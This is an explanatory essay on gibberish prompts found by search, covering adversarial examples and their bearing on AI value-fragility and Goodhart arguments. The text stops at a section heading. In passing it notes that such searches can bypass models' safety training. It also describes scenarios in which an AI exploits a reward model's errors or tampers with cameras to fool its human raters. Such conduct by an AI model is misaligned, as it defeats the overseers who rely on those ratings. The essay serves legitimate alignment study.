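# Unnatural prompts that work on language models: evidence that learned concepts diverge from human meaning, or harmless artifacts?

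## What unnatural prompts are and the two readings of them

An unnatural prompt is a string of text that people find unintelligible but that reliably draws a particular output from a language model, the kind of program that underlies ChatGPT. Computer searches find these strings, which often work better than a plain question. Researchers have known of them since 2019 but disagree about what they mean. Some think they show that a model's concepts differ from the human concepts they resemble, in ways that strong optimization exposes. Others think they are harmless by-products of searching a huge number of possible strings.

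*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) gives a typical case. OPT-1.3b, an openly available language model with 1.3 billion parameters, had to name the continent on which a place lies. Each question followed a template, with the place's name at [X] and the model's answer at [Y]. A person might write "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". The search found "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", and the model got more continents right with that than with sensible templates that people had written. Templates found by search also did better on average across two dozen such tasks. Kervadec and colleagues call this paradoxical, because the model learned to reproduce the statistics of ordinary language, yet it answers better when the input lies completely outside them.

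### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, word fragments and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. OPT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens. The Antarctica template is five tokens long, and "sequelsStationrough" looks like three tokens run together. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The *prompt* is the text that someone gives the model.

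Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts a large body of existing text well. That body of text, with its habits about which strings are common and which never occur, is the *training distribution*, and a string unlike anything in it is *off-distribution*. *Perplexity* puts a number on this. It measures how surprising a string t₁…tₙ is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁) )

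A perplexity of 400 means that the model predicted each token about as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 400 equally likely ones. Guessing blindly from OPT's whole vocabulary would give a perplexity of 50,265. On OPT-1.3b, Kervadec and colleagues measured about 400 for human templates and about 30,000 for search-found ones, which is more than half the value for blind guessing. Search-found prompts are odd in their choice of tokens as well as their order. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that these prompts rely on tokens that are rare in the training text.

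*Learned concept*, a looser term, means whatever inside a trained model sorts inputs roughly as people would using a word such as "face" or "good answer". It might be a single unit of the network, a direction in its internal activity, or the whole network's output score.

### How token search works

The Antarctica template came from AutoPrompt, a method that Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built to find out what language models know. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in blanks. In one task, the model had to judge film reviews. Each prompt consisted of a review, a short string and a blank, in that order. The probability the model gave to words like "marvelous" in the blank counted toward a positive rating. AutoPrompt searched for a single string to use with every review.

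1. The program starts with filler, a row of identical placeholder tokens where the string will go.
2. For a given position, it estimates how much every possible replacement token would help. Each token corresponds to a vector of numbers, w. One backward pass through the network yields a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the vector at that position would most raise the log-probability of the right answer. The product w · ∇log p(answer | prompt) then gives an estimate for the whole vocabulary at once.
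3. It shortlists the tokens with the highest estimates, 10 or 100 of them in the film-review experiments.
4. It tests each candidate by running the model on a separate batch of examples, and it keeps the best.
5. It repeats this many times and returns the string that did best on examples held back from the search.

The shortlist makes the search practical. OPT's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, and even testing every single-token swap in one string would take a quarter of a million runs of the model. But the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change, so the program has to check its estimates by running the model on the shortlisted candidates.

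Nothing in this loop rewards readability. For RoBERTa, the search selected "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", and with that string the model classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with the handwritten "this movie was". When the task was to name the position an athlete plays, the search produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is ungrammatical, though most of it plainly relates to sport. Shin and colleagues took such results as encouraging evidence that the models contained more knowledge than handwritten questions had elicited. They also reported that the search is sometimes brittle, and that when one answer dominates the training examples, it often finds strings that merely make that answer more likely. This may explain some of the success of the Antarctica template, which contains the name of a continent.

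Later methods work in much the same way. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which appeared in 2023 and is now the usual choice, picks positions and shortlisted tokens partly at random, tries a batch of these substitutions, and keeps the best one. These methods can also find strings that bypass a model's safety training, which is why much of the literature treats unnatural prompts as a security problem.

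Search can also find readable prompts that have nothing to do with the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had one model write instructions unrelated to the task and kept those that helped. With the best of them, the recent model Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, against 68% with prompts from an optimizer that could see the task. Because these prompts are readable, they are not unnatural in the sense used here, but they suggest that newer models are still sensitive to irrelevant input.

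### Forcing an output and maximizing a concept

All the searches above fix an output a and look for a prompt q that makes it likely, by maximizing log P(a | q). The output can be longer than one word. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) collected 100 answers that a model gave to an ordinary prompt, then searched for a different string that made those answers likely. For "Name two ways to aerate soil." they found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". They also asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the answers, and it suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" The garbled string was much closer to the original prompt on their measure of how far two prompts' answers differ, with a distance of 3.7 compared with 19.4 for GPT-4's guess.

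A second kind of search looks for the input that most strongly activates something inside the model. Researchers who study models' internals call this *feature visualization*, or "dreaming". *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) writes the objective as x* = argmax f(x), where f(x) is how strongly the input x activates one learned direction in the network. The search methods are nearly the same as for the first kind. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) points out that the two tasks differ mainly in whether the target is the model's output or something inside it.

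They differ much more in what we can learn from them, because a model can arrive at the same output in many ways. Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make the model Pythia-12B predict the word "dog" most strongly. They had to ban every token containing "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeated the word. Repetition makes "dog" a likely next word, but it doesn't show the model's idea of a perfect dog. Similarly, the Antarctica template shows that an odd prompt can produce the right continent, but not what the model would rank as the clearest example of a continent. To see a concept at its extreme, one has to maximize the concept itself rather than an output.

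Thompson and colleagues did this for a unit in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases introducing an example. Fairly ordinary text ending in "so for example" raised its activation to about 7. It also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". The strongest inputs reached about 10, and one of them read "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example". The unit may represent a human concept with some noise around it, or a concept whose extreme lies somewhere no person would put it. This case can't settle much, because at activations below 5 the same unit responds to many unrelated things. A single unit often responds to a mixture of concepts, and that mixing may be why its strongest input looks strange. Cardoso and colleagues instead use directions from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a model's activity into many parts, only a few of which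 are active at a time. These parts tend to match single ideas better than units do.

Most token strings are gibberish, so a search with no preference for fluent text will end in gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore maximize f(t) − λ · (average surprise per token), where a higher λ penalizes unlikely text more heavily, and they report results for a range of λ values. Image models have a similar problem. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature*, a write-up of experiments with the same method, notes that maximizing a unit in an image model mostly gives noise or harsh contrast unless one adds a preference for smoothness. Such preferences make the results easier to interpret but less clear as evidence about the concept, since with a high λ some of the human look of the result comes from the penalty.

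### The divergence reading

On the divergence reading, unnatural prompts show that learned concepts differ from human ones in ways that matter under optimization. *Reasons not to trust AI* says directly that AIs seem to have "alien concepts", and that the problem persists even where an AI otherwise seems to grasp a concept quite well. It cites AIs' vulnerability to *adversarial examples* as a primary piece of evidence. These are inputs that someone builds by search so that a model judges them very differently from a person.

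The best argument that learned concepts diverge from human ones is that training compares the model with the data only on the training distribution. Many internal rules could agree with the human concept there and differ from it elsewhere, and nothing in the process favors the rule that people use. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that gives this argument some support. They trained an image classifier only on adversarial examples, and it still performed well on ordinary, unmodified test pictures. So the patterns in those adversarial images were real regularities that help distinguish classes of pictures, but that people do not notice. If unnatural prompts work similarly, the model has learned something true about its data that is foreign to us, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

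The other half of the argument concerns *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly a process selects for a high score. Token search is one source of this pressure, and training can be another. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), most schemes for building safe AI depend on a helper model that trains or checks the main one. If the helper's score is the training signal, training rewards the main system for whatever raises that score, including exploiting the helper's mistakes, even with no human attacker. This is why the argument interests people who think that if a powerful system optimized for a slightly wrong description of human values, most of what matters would be lost.

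### The artifact reading

Defenders of the artifact reading regard unnatural prompts as by-products of search that provide little evidence about the model's learned concepts. They have three replies, each of which could fail without undermining the others.

*Any function of many inputs has such points.* Training shapes a model's behavior on text, which makes up a tiny fraction of the 3 × 10²³ possible five-token strings. The function still has a value for every other string, and a search will find the strings where that value happens to be high. If a score's errors were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest error among that many strings would be about ten standard deviations above the mean, however good the score was on average. Real errors are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a single startling string is weak evidence about a concept's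 typical quality.

People have counterparts to unnatural prompts, such as optical illusions and jingles that stick, but we found those by luck and craft. One run of Thompson and colleagues' search, at their published settings, scores about 77,000 candidate strings on the same frozen network, which, unlike a person, is unaffected by earlier attempts. Nobody has run a comparable search on a person or computed the gradient of a person's judgment with respect to every word they read. That may be the only reason we know of no gibberish that works on people.

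*Ordinary use stays on-distribution.* Users type language, and models mostly produce likely text, so neither is apt to stumble on a string of perplexity 30,000. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, give the idea a mathematical form. The usual search asks which prompt q makes the answer a most probable. A more sensible question is which prompt probably lies behind the answer, and by Bayes' rule

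P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) · P(q).

The usual search ignores the last factor, the probability of the prompt itself, and they argue that this is why it produces gibberish. They built a sampler that uses both factors and tested it on a small Llama model with a set of trivia questions. It produced prompts nearly as fluent as the real questions, though the model was slightly less confident in the answer.

This is probably the most persuasive recent case for the artifact reading, though the experiments support it less clearly than the formula does. Adding the missing factor, P(q), to ordinary token search from a random start still produced gibberish. The successful sampler also searched differently, and it started from a readable question that a second model had generated backward from the answer. The gibberish from plain token search still made the answer far more probable than the real question did.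 Someone who holds the divergence reading can accept the mathematics and reply that there is no reason to include P(q) when the only aim is to maximize the score.

A similar answer applies to the argument from dimension. If every function of many inputs has such points, then every learned concept has them, which is roughly what the divergence reading requires. A universal defect can still be harmful, so the case for harmlessness has to rest on the claim about ordinary use, perhaps supported by the comparison with people, who get by well enough with whatever weak points they have.

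### What each reading predicts

The two readings lead to different expectations on at least five points. One point concerns *adversarial training*, which means using a search to find inputs that fool a model and then training the model on them.

| Question | Divergence reading | Artifact reading |
|---|---|---|
| Do strings found on one model work on another? | Yes, because models trained on similar data pick up the same nonhuman patterns | Mostly not, because each network has its own accidents |
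| Do the strings contain meaningful content? | Little that a person would connect with the output | Recognizable fragments do much of the work, and the rest is filler |
| What does adversarial training do? | It removes known strings, and a new search finds others just as alien | What remains is harder to find and looks more sensible to people |
| Are people susceptible? | No, or only to much milder effects | Yes, given a comparably intense search |
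| Do such inputs appear without a deliberate search? | Yes, wherever training or planning pushes hard on a learned score | No, ordinary training and use do not reach them |

Some of these tests separate the two readings better than others. Transfer is easy to measure but hard to interpret. If strings failed to transfer between models, each model's concepts might still differ from human ones in their own way. If they did transfer, the cause might be accidents that models share because developers build them to similar designs. Meaningful fragments are also hard to interpret, because a string can contain the right word but get its extra strength from the nonsense around it, as with the "for example" unit. On the argument from dimension alone, we should expect some bad strings to survive adversarial training, so survival by itself would count against neither reading, and how strange the surviving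 strings look is more informative.

The question about deliberate search is the one most directly relevant to safety. If only a deliberate search can find these inputs, whoever runs a model has a security problem and can guard against attackers. But if training can find them without anyone looking for them, keeping attackers out would not help, because the problem is using a learned score as a target at all.

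## The argument from unnatural prompts to the fragility of human values

The danger of using a learned score as a target depends on how much harm a small error in the score can do. *Value fragility* is the claim that optimizing for a slightly wrong description of human values can destroy most of what people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued for this in a 2009 essay. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum that has hosted much of this debate, compares it to dialing a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend.

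Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one part of human values and keeps the rest. A mind without boredom might find the best experience it could have and replay it forever. A mind that wanted to feel it had helped a friend, but did not care whether it had, would settle for the feeling. A mind that valued everything humans value except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

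Yudkowsky thought that even a very intelligent mind wouldn't notice if it lacked a human value such as boredom. Any agent benefits from some exploration, but it can work out how much is useful and then stop. Human boredom is a desire for novelty for its own sake, which evolution happened to give us, and a mind without that desire has no reason to want it. He allowed that leaving out some values would destroy only part of the future's value, but claimed that there was more than one whose omission alone would make the future worthless.

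Each of these examples is something a programmer might forget when writing down human values by hand, and none involves neural networks. Developers now train AI systems on data instead, so the relevant errors are those in the concepts the systems learn. This is why unnatural prompts came to matter to the argument.

### Faces with noses

In her 2022 essay on existential risk from AI, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace argues that learned concepts don't make the same kind of error as handwritten lists. Human faces could be called fragile in the same sense as human values, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, but networks that generate faces don't leave out the nose. On a website that shows computer-generated portraits, Grace found almost none that were blatantly misshapen, though she once saw a face made of neon green goo. An adult who forgets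 boredom when listing values from memory is making the same kind of mistake as a child who forgets the nose when drawing a face from memory.

Grace also thinks Yudkowsky's examples test the wrong thing, because they show that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero, but are little evidence about smaller errors spread over many components. People's values differ, perhaps even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range. An AI whose values fell within that range might be no worse than a stranger in charge. She says she can't describe a value system that is close enough to ours to come out of training on human examples but would still be disastrous. She asks whether it would have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little more than joy.

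A short proof supports part of this. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s and U′(s) the learned estimate, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Call the best outcome by the true measure s\*, and the best by the learned estimate s′. Then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s\*) − ε ≥ U(s\*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that s′ has the highest estimate. However hard the AI searches, it loses at most 2ε. If the error in learned values were limited in this way, human values would not be fragile in any sense that mattered.

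The proof requires the error to be small for *every* outcome, but ordinary testing can show only that it is small on average, over outcomes like those in the test. A function could pass such a test and still be wildly wrong about one outcome in a trillion, and then the proof guarantees nothing useful. Camera tampering is a fairly concrete candidate for the disaster that Grace could not describe. Suppose people rate outcomes by watching camera footage, and a network learns to predict their ratings. The network may do this very well in ordinary situations, but it will also give a high rating to an outcome in which the AI has tampered with the cameras so that everything looks fine. Its learned values contain no odd theory of justice and match ours nearly everywhere, but they fail on outcomes that a strong search is likely to find.

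### The "faciest possible thing"

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, replied to the face argument, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked what he meant, he explained that AI systems can work out what a face is, but if you ask them for the "faciest possible thing", the result doesn't look much like a human face. Searches for images that maximize a classifier's score do often end in noise or strange patterns. His point was that Grace had looked at typical outputs, whereas an AI pursuing a goal would look for extreme ones.

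The dispute that followed depended on how face generators work. The portraits on Grace's website came from a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. It had learned by competing with a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from photographs. One commenter argued that "faciest" naturally means the most probable face according to the generator. Setting all the random numbers to zero, the center of the distribution they normally come from, produces that face. The commenter did this and got an ordinary human face.

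Defenders of Soares replied that this is the most typical face, and that an agent with a goal doesn't aim for typicality. Someone trying to write a superb essay wants the essay of the highest quality, not the most probable one, which for a language model may be a single word repeated over and over. The right comparison, they argued, is therefore with the discriminator, which judges whether something is a face, and the test is to search for the picture it scores highest.

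This seems right as far as it goes. A generator's good samples show that it has learned the distribution of faces, and they reveal very little about the highest point of a separate scoring function. But Soares's reply needs an extra assumption, that an AI would choose plans by maximizing a score. Another commenter questioned this and suggested that an AI could plan in the way that image generators draw. It would sample from the plans it considers realistic, while favoring the good ones:

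P(plan | good) ∝ P(good | plan) · P(plan).

This is the formula that Nando Tezoh and colleagues applied to prompts, with the last factor again steering the search away from bizarre inputs.

One commenter countered that keeping plans realistic could rule out the best ones. Realism works well for faces because the faces we want are typical of the training data. But nobody has examples of plans for doing what no human has managed, so a model trained on existing plans might assign the best of them a very low probability. As a test, the commenter proposed training an image generator on everything except faces, then steering it toward faces with a classifier, and predicted that the results would be nightmarish or very hard to get. If so, staying close to the training data is a safeguard mainly for familiar tasks.

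### Adversarial and extremal Goodhart

Both sides were arguing about *Goodhart's law*. A *proxy* is a measurable score that stands in for what we want, and under Goodhart's law it tends to stop tracking that target once someone optimizes for it. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, divided the law into several types, two of which matter here.

In *extremal Goodhart*, optimization pushes the proxy outside the range in which it tracked the target. Sweetness was a decent guide to nutrition when sugar was scarce, but it stopped being one after people became good at producing sugar, even though nobody had intended to exploit the taste for it. *Adversarial Goodhart* requires an agent that exploits the proxy for its own goal, such as a factory manager who meets a production quota with useless goods.

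In 2019, a commenter on an earlier post of Grace's used this division against the argument from adversarial examples. Such examples fall under adversarial Goodhart, because somebody searches for an input that fools the network. An AI that optimizes the world for an imperfect idea of the good is closer to extremal Goodhart. Adversarial examples prove that human and machine concepts differ dramatically on some inputs. But perhaps only an adversary would find those inputs, in which case, the commenter wrote, "we are fine". The commenter also proposed much the same test as Soares later did: find the picture that a classifier rates most catlike, and see whether it looks like a cat.

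Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, had already given a reason to doubt that the two types are separate in this case. Suppose a neural network takes in the state of the world and estimates how much of some valued feature it contains. An AI that acts to raise the estimate is choosing the network's input to maximize its output, which is the standard way to make an adversarial example. This requires no malicious attacker, because the AI's own planning searches for such inputs.

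How the AI plans still matters. An attacker with access to the network's internals can follow the gradient to an input that ordinary trial and error would never reach. An AI that compares a few hundred sensible plans is running a far weaker search, even if it always picks the plan with the highest score. The absence of an adversary is reassuring if bad inputs are rare and the search is modest, but much less so if the AI searches as hard as an attacker would.

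### Would better training remove the errors?

Grace's 2019 post also started a long exchange between two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Rohin Shah, about whether learned concepts could come to match human ones. Wentworth objected that people who say an AI's values will be "close" to human values have not said how to measure closeness. A network may represent two outcomes as nearly the same when people would consider them completely different. Value might therefore be robust to errors that are small by human standards but fragile to errors that are small by the network's measure.

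Shah answered that machine learning seems good at learning which things are similar. He accepted that image classifiers had learned concepts that predict labels but aren't the ones we care about, and he attributed this to poor data. He expected a network to learn roughly the human concept of a tree, though perhaps not of a Christmas tree, if it had many more images under more conditions, had touch and perhaps sound, and could act on the world and see what happens.

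Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values. Trees are clusters of matter, and a model that represents them predicts the world better, but he thought one could predict the world well without attributing values to anything. Values also concern situations that never arise, and people disagree about them far more than about trees. The point about prediction looks weaker now than it did in 2019, because language models learn by predicting what people write, which is hard to do well without some grasp of what people approve of. The point about situations that never arise is harder to answer, because text about familiar choices may not settle strange ones.

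By the end, Shah and Wentworth were partly answering different questions. Shah was predicting what would happen, while Wentworth wanted a way to check that a network's concept matched ours. He thought a match that nobody could verify was useless for safety, much as an engineer would not build a record-breaking bridge merely because earlier bridges had stood. Unnatural prompts bear on both questions, but they do more to weaken the hope of checking, because nobody would think to try such strings without a search.

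Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had disagreed about a similar matter in 2018, in an exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes at length. Yudkowsky expected "weird squiggles" in any function that gradient descent, the standard training method, produces. He meant inputs that lie outside the training data but look typical by its standards, and that the function labels in ways people did not intend. He did not think more computing power would remove them, at least in any amount available in this universe. He also did not expect anyone to find a competitive training method without them before people began trying to build AI with general, humanlike abilities. He would have been glad to be wrong, and said he would recommend giving Ian Goodfellow, then a leading researcher on adversarial examples, a billion dollars for the problem if Goodfellow could put it to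 use.

Christiano guessed that squiggles come from a shortage of capacity. A network needs more capacity to classify all altered versions of natural images correctly than to classify most of them, and standard training requires only most. He thought adversarial training would probably produce a network that resists such alterations, given enough capacity and data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reviews later experiments on images and tentatively favors Christiano's view.

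Gibberish prompts don't quite fit Yudkowsky's description of a squiggle, because a string with a perplexity of 30,000 looks atypical of the training data, and a simple check for improbable text would flag it. These prompts are therefore better evidence that learned functions behave oddly on inputs far from their training data than that such functions have hidden failures on normal-looking inputs.

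Christiano's prediction is limited in a different way, because it only concerns altered versions of natural images, which stay close to examples that people have labeled. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* pointed out that adversarial training needs both a limit on what the attacker may do and correct labels for what the attacker produces. For images, researchers usually assume that a picture within a small distance of a labeled one deserves the same label. An AI searching over plans for the whole world has no such limit, and we have no measure of distance that would show that two futures deserve the same rating. Developers could ask people to rate each new future, but that is slow, and the people might be wrong. So even if Christiano is right about images, that wouldn't settle much about plans.

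### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the argument from unnatural prompts to a worthless future runs as follows.

1. Search can find strings, images or other inputs that break a learned concept: the network gives them a very high score, and people would not count them as instances of the concept at all.
2. The cause is general. Training checks a concept only against examples, so a learned idea of a good outcome would have such inputs too.
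3. A powerful AI would choose its plans by this learned idea, taking whichever plan scored highest.
4. A search strong enough to find the highest-scoring plan would land on one of these inputs, even though nobody was looking for one.
5. The score would stay fixed, and nobody would correct it or stop the plan in time.
6. Human values are fragile, so a plan that scored highest by mistake would lack something essential and be worth almost nothing.
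7. Therefore an AI optimizing its learned idea of good would reach a worthless result.

Unnatural prompts support only premise 1, and those that merely force an output, like the Antarctica template, support it weakly. Adversarial images and searches that maximize a concept directly are better evidence for it.

People who hope that richer data or adversarial training will help are disputing premise 2, that a learned idea of good would have the same weakness. Grace mainly objects to premise 6. The 2ε proof suggests that she is right about errors that are small everywhere, and that the argument depends on errors that are rare and large.

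The objection that no adversary is present contradicts premise 4. On this view, the bad inputs exist, but an AI would not come across them in its ordinary work. Mind's comparison answers this objection directly if the AI maximizes a neural network's estimate, but it is a weaker answer if the AI considers only familiar kinds of plans.

One objection to premises 3 and 5 is that an AI need not maximize a frozen score. Shah conceded that freezing a learned idea of human values and then making the AI much more capable was reasonably likely to go badly, but he expected the AI to go on learning. He also wanted AI systems that try to help, as a personal assistant does without a full theory of the employer's values, rather than systems that guess at human values and then optimize the guess. Similar hopes apply to a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences to score a language model's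 answers. It is probably the closest thing today to a learned idea of good that is used as a target. If training drives the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates, people can mark those answers down and retrain the reward model.

This works only if people can see what is wrong with the answers, and the case of the tampered cameras is a problem because they can't. Another difficulty is the amount of training required, which Charlie Steiner raised in a comment on John_Maxwell's 2019 post *The Goodhart Game*. To train a network so that its highest-scoring inputs are good ones, developers need examples of what a search finds, and each example requires training a model that needs training examples of its own. Steiner concluded that systems built this way would always be behind the state of the art. That may overstate the problem, since developers can update one model repeatedly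 instead of starting afresh, but they still have to correct it as fast as the search finds new errors.

The objection that knowing a concept differs from caring about it also denies premise 3, though people who make it are usually pessimists. An AI could have an excellent concept of human values and choose its plans by some other standard. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that trained minds will care about odd correlates of the training signal. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and we ended up with complicated tastes in food, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. Understanding what evolution selected for doesn't change those tastes.

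If this is right, removing every squiggle from an AI's concept of good would not make the AI safe, and finding squiggles would not show that the AI was dangerous. In the 2022 discussion, one participant said he had been explaining for a decade that an AI would know what people value and not care. His opponent replied that knowledge still matters if it comes early enough, because developers who can build an accurate model of human values before an AI becomes powerful can use that model to train it. The learned concept would then be the target of training, so its behavior under strong optimization would matter again.

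### How much optimization the argument needs

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, notes that Yudkowsky's original essay leaves it unclear whether value fragility requires *extreme* optimization. Paperclips, the stock example of a goal alien to humans, are so different from human values that even a mild effort to fill the world with them produces little that people value. To illustrate a slight difference, Carlsmith suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. In ordinary circumstances it would probably behave much like an AI with the right concepts. He thinks it usually takes a fairly extreme search to make the two diverge, though he regards how much is needed as an open question.

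Carlsmith also questions whether powerful AIs must optimize so hard. An agent's intelligence may vary separately from how intensely it pursues its goals, whereas on the usual account, any very intelligent agent with goals will optimize to an extreme.

A worked example shows how much the amount of selection can matter. Suppose one candidate plan in 10,000 is junk, and the proxy rates every junk plan above everything else. If an AI considers n plans and takes the one with the highest rating, it avoids junk only when none of the n is junk, so

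P(junk) = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Method of choosing | Chance of junk |
|---|---|
| One plan at random | 0.01% |
| Best of 10 by proxy | about 0.1% |
| Best of 10,000 | about 63% |
| Best of 100,000 | over 99.99% |
| Random draw from the top 1% by proxy | 1% |

The proxy is equally flawed in every row. An AI that chose the best of 10 would seem reliable for a long time, and the same AI with 10,000 times as much search would fail almost every time. This is one way a method could work well in testing and then fail as systems grow more capable.

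The last row is a form of limited optimization, and researchers call a system that does this a *quantilizer*. The top 1% of plans includes all the junk, but only one in a hundred of those plans is junk. In general, drawing at random from the top fraction q makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was among the original candidates. This limit holds no matter what errors the proxy makes or how large they are. Taking the best of 100 carries about the same risk in this example, so modest selection may be tolerable without any special design.

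But the ceiling applies to brilliant plans too. If only one candidate in a million would solve a hard problem, a draw from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Pessimists rely largely on this point to argue against limited optimization, because people will want powerful AI for problems that ordinary plans don't solve. Small risks also add up. An AI that draws from the top 1% for 100 separate decisions has about a 63% chance of choosing junk at least once, which is far too high if a single junk plan can be catastrophic.

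The example assumes the worst about the proxy. A real proxy would probably rate some junk low, which would reduce the danger. On the other hand, the calculation treats the candidates as independent random draws from a source that rarely produces junk, which is optimistic. Token search, guided by gradients, can find strings far too rare to turn up in 100,000 random draws. If an AI planned this way, the number of plans it considered would greatly understate how hard it was optimizing. The example also holds the proxy fixed and assumes that nobody reviews the chosen plan before the AI carries it out. A reviewer who caught nine junk plans in ten would cut the risk from a top-1% draw to about 0.1%, provided that whatever fooled the proxy did not also fool the reviewer.

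## Theory: whether every function of many inputs has such points

The junk plans in that example were assumed to exist. If the argument from dimension is right, real bad inputs need no special explanation either. Most of the mathematics concerns images, where researchers can measure how much an input has changed, so it only partly applies to text.

### Counting strings

OPT's vocabulary allows 3.2 × 10²³ five-token strings. If each had a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ of making the model give some chosen answer, about 300,000 of them would do so by chance.

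Almost all of the strings that work would be gibberish. If we treat readable text as a choice among 400 tokens at each position, which matches the perplexity of the human templates that Kervadec and colleagues measured, about 400⁵ ≈ 10¹³ five-token strings are readable, or one in 30 billion. Readable strings are surely more likely to work than random ones, but even if they were a million times more likely, only about ten of them would work, compared with 300,000 gibberish strings. So a search that ends in gibberish doesn't show that gibberish works especially well on the model.

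Counting explains less about how the search succeeds. If working strings were scattered at random, one in every 10¹⁸, the 77,000 strings that Thompson and colleagues' search scores in one run would have about a 1 in 13 trillion chance of including any of them. Token searches regularly succeed, so either working strings are much more common than that, or slightly better strings lead the search toward much better ones, which wouldn't happen by luck alone. Both are probably true.

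Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what came next. They succeeded over 97% of the time on each of three models when the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model already ranked highest. The rate fell to 46% on the model Falcon-7b when they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking. Still, adding four or fewer tokens sometimes moved a token from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

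The 46% is awkward for the simplest version of the counting argument. Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, which allows 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of ten tokens. If each prompt picked the next token at random, every target would have about 2 × 10⁴³ prompts that produced it, yet the search failed for more than half of the targets. It may simply have missed them, since a failed search can't prove that no prompt exists. But the network's structure may also rule some outputs out. Bhargava and colleagues prove that this can happen in a single attention layer, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. No k added tokens can produce a target output if

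‖Y⊥‖ > k·γ.

Here Y⊥ is the part of the layer's output that is perpendicular to the target, for some token of the passage and computed without the added tokens. γ limits how much of Y⊥ each added token can cancel. The theorem covers one layer and not a whole model, but it clearly shows that a huge number of possible inputs does not guarantee that every output is reachable.

### Many small changes that add up

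The best-known argument from dimension comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They start with a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The best attack raises the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε, so the change is η = ε·sign(w), and the score rises by

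w·η = ε·Σ|wᵢ| = ε·m·n,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. No single input changes by more than ε, but the total effect grows with n. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, leaving an effect of about ε·m·√n if the weights are similar in size. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the aligned change is about 28 times as effective as random noise.

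Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common designs are nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. They tested this by applying the same recipe to networks, with the gradient in place of the weights. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, changes of 0.25 per pixel made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the altered digits easily.

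Token search uses the same approximation to shortlist replacement tokens, but swapping a token is not a tiny change, so the linear account explains the shortlist better than it explains why the final string works. Even for images, the account is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones.

Another of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments is closer to gibberish prompts. They gave their digit classifiers 10,000 images of random noise, in which a person would see no digit. One network assigned some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the images. They didn't have to search for such images, because a nearly linear score can become extreme on inputs far from the training data, such as noise.

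But a different design, the radial basis function network, made no such errors on noise. Its units respond only near a learned center, so it has no confidence in any class far from the training data. It did misclassify altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. So not every function of many inputs has points where it is confidently wrong. However, these networks also generalize poorly to legitimate inputs that differ from their training examples. A more defensible claim is that functions which extrapolate well enough to be useful tend to have such points.

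### Two spheres

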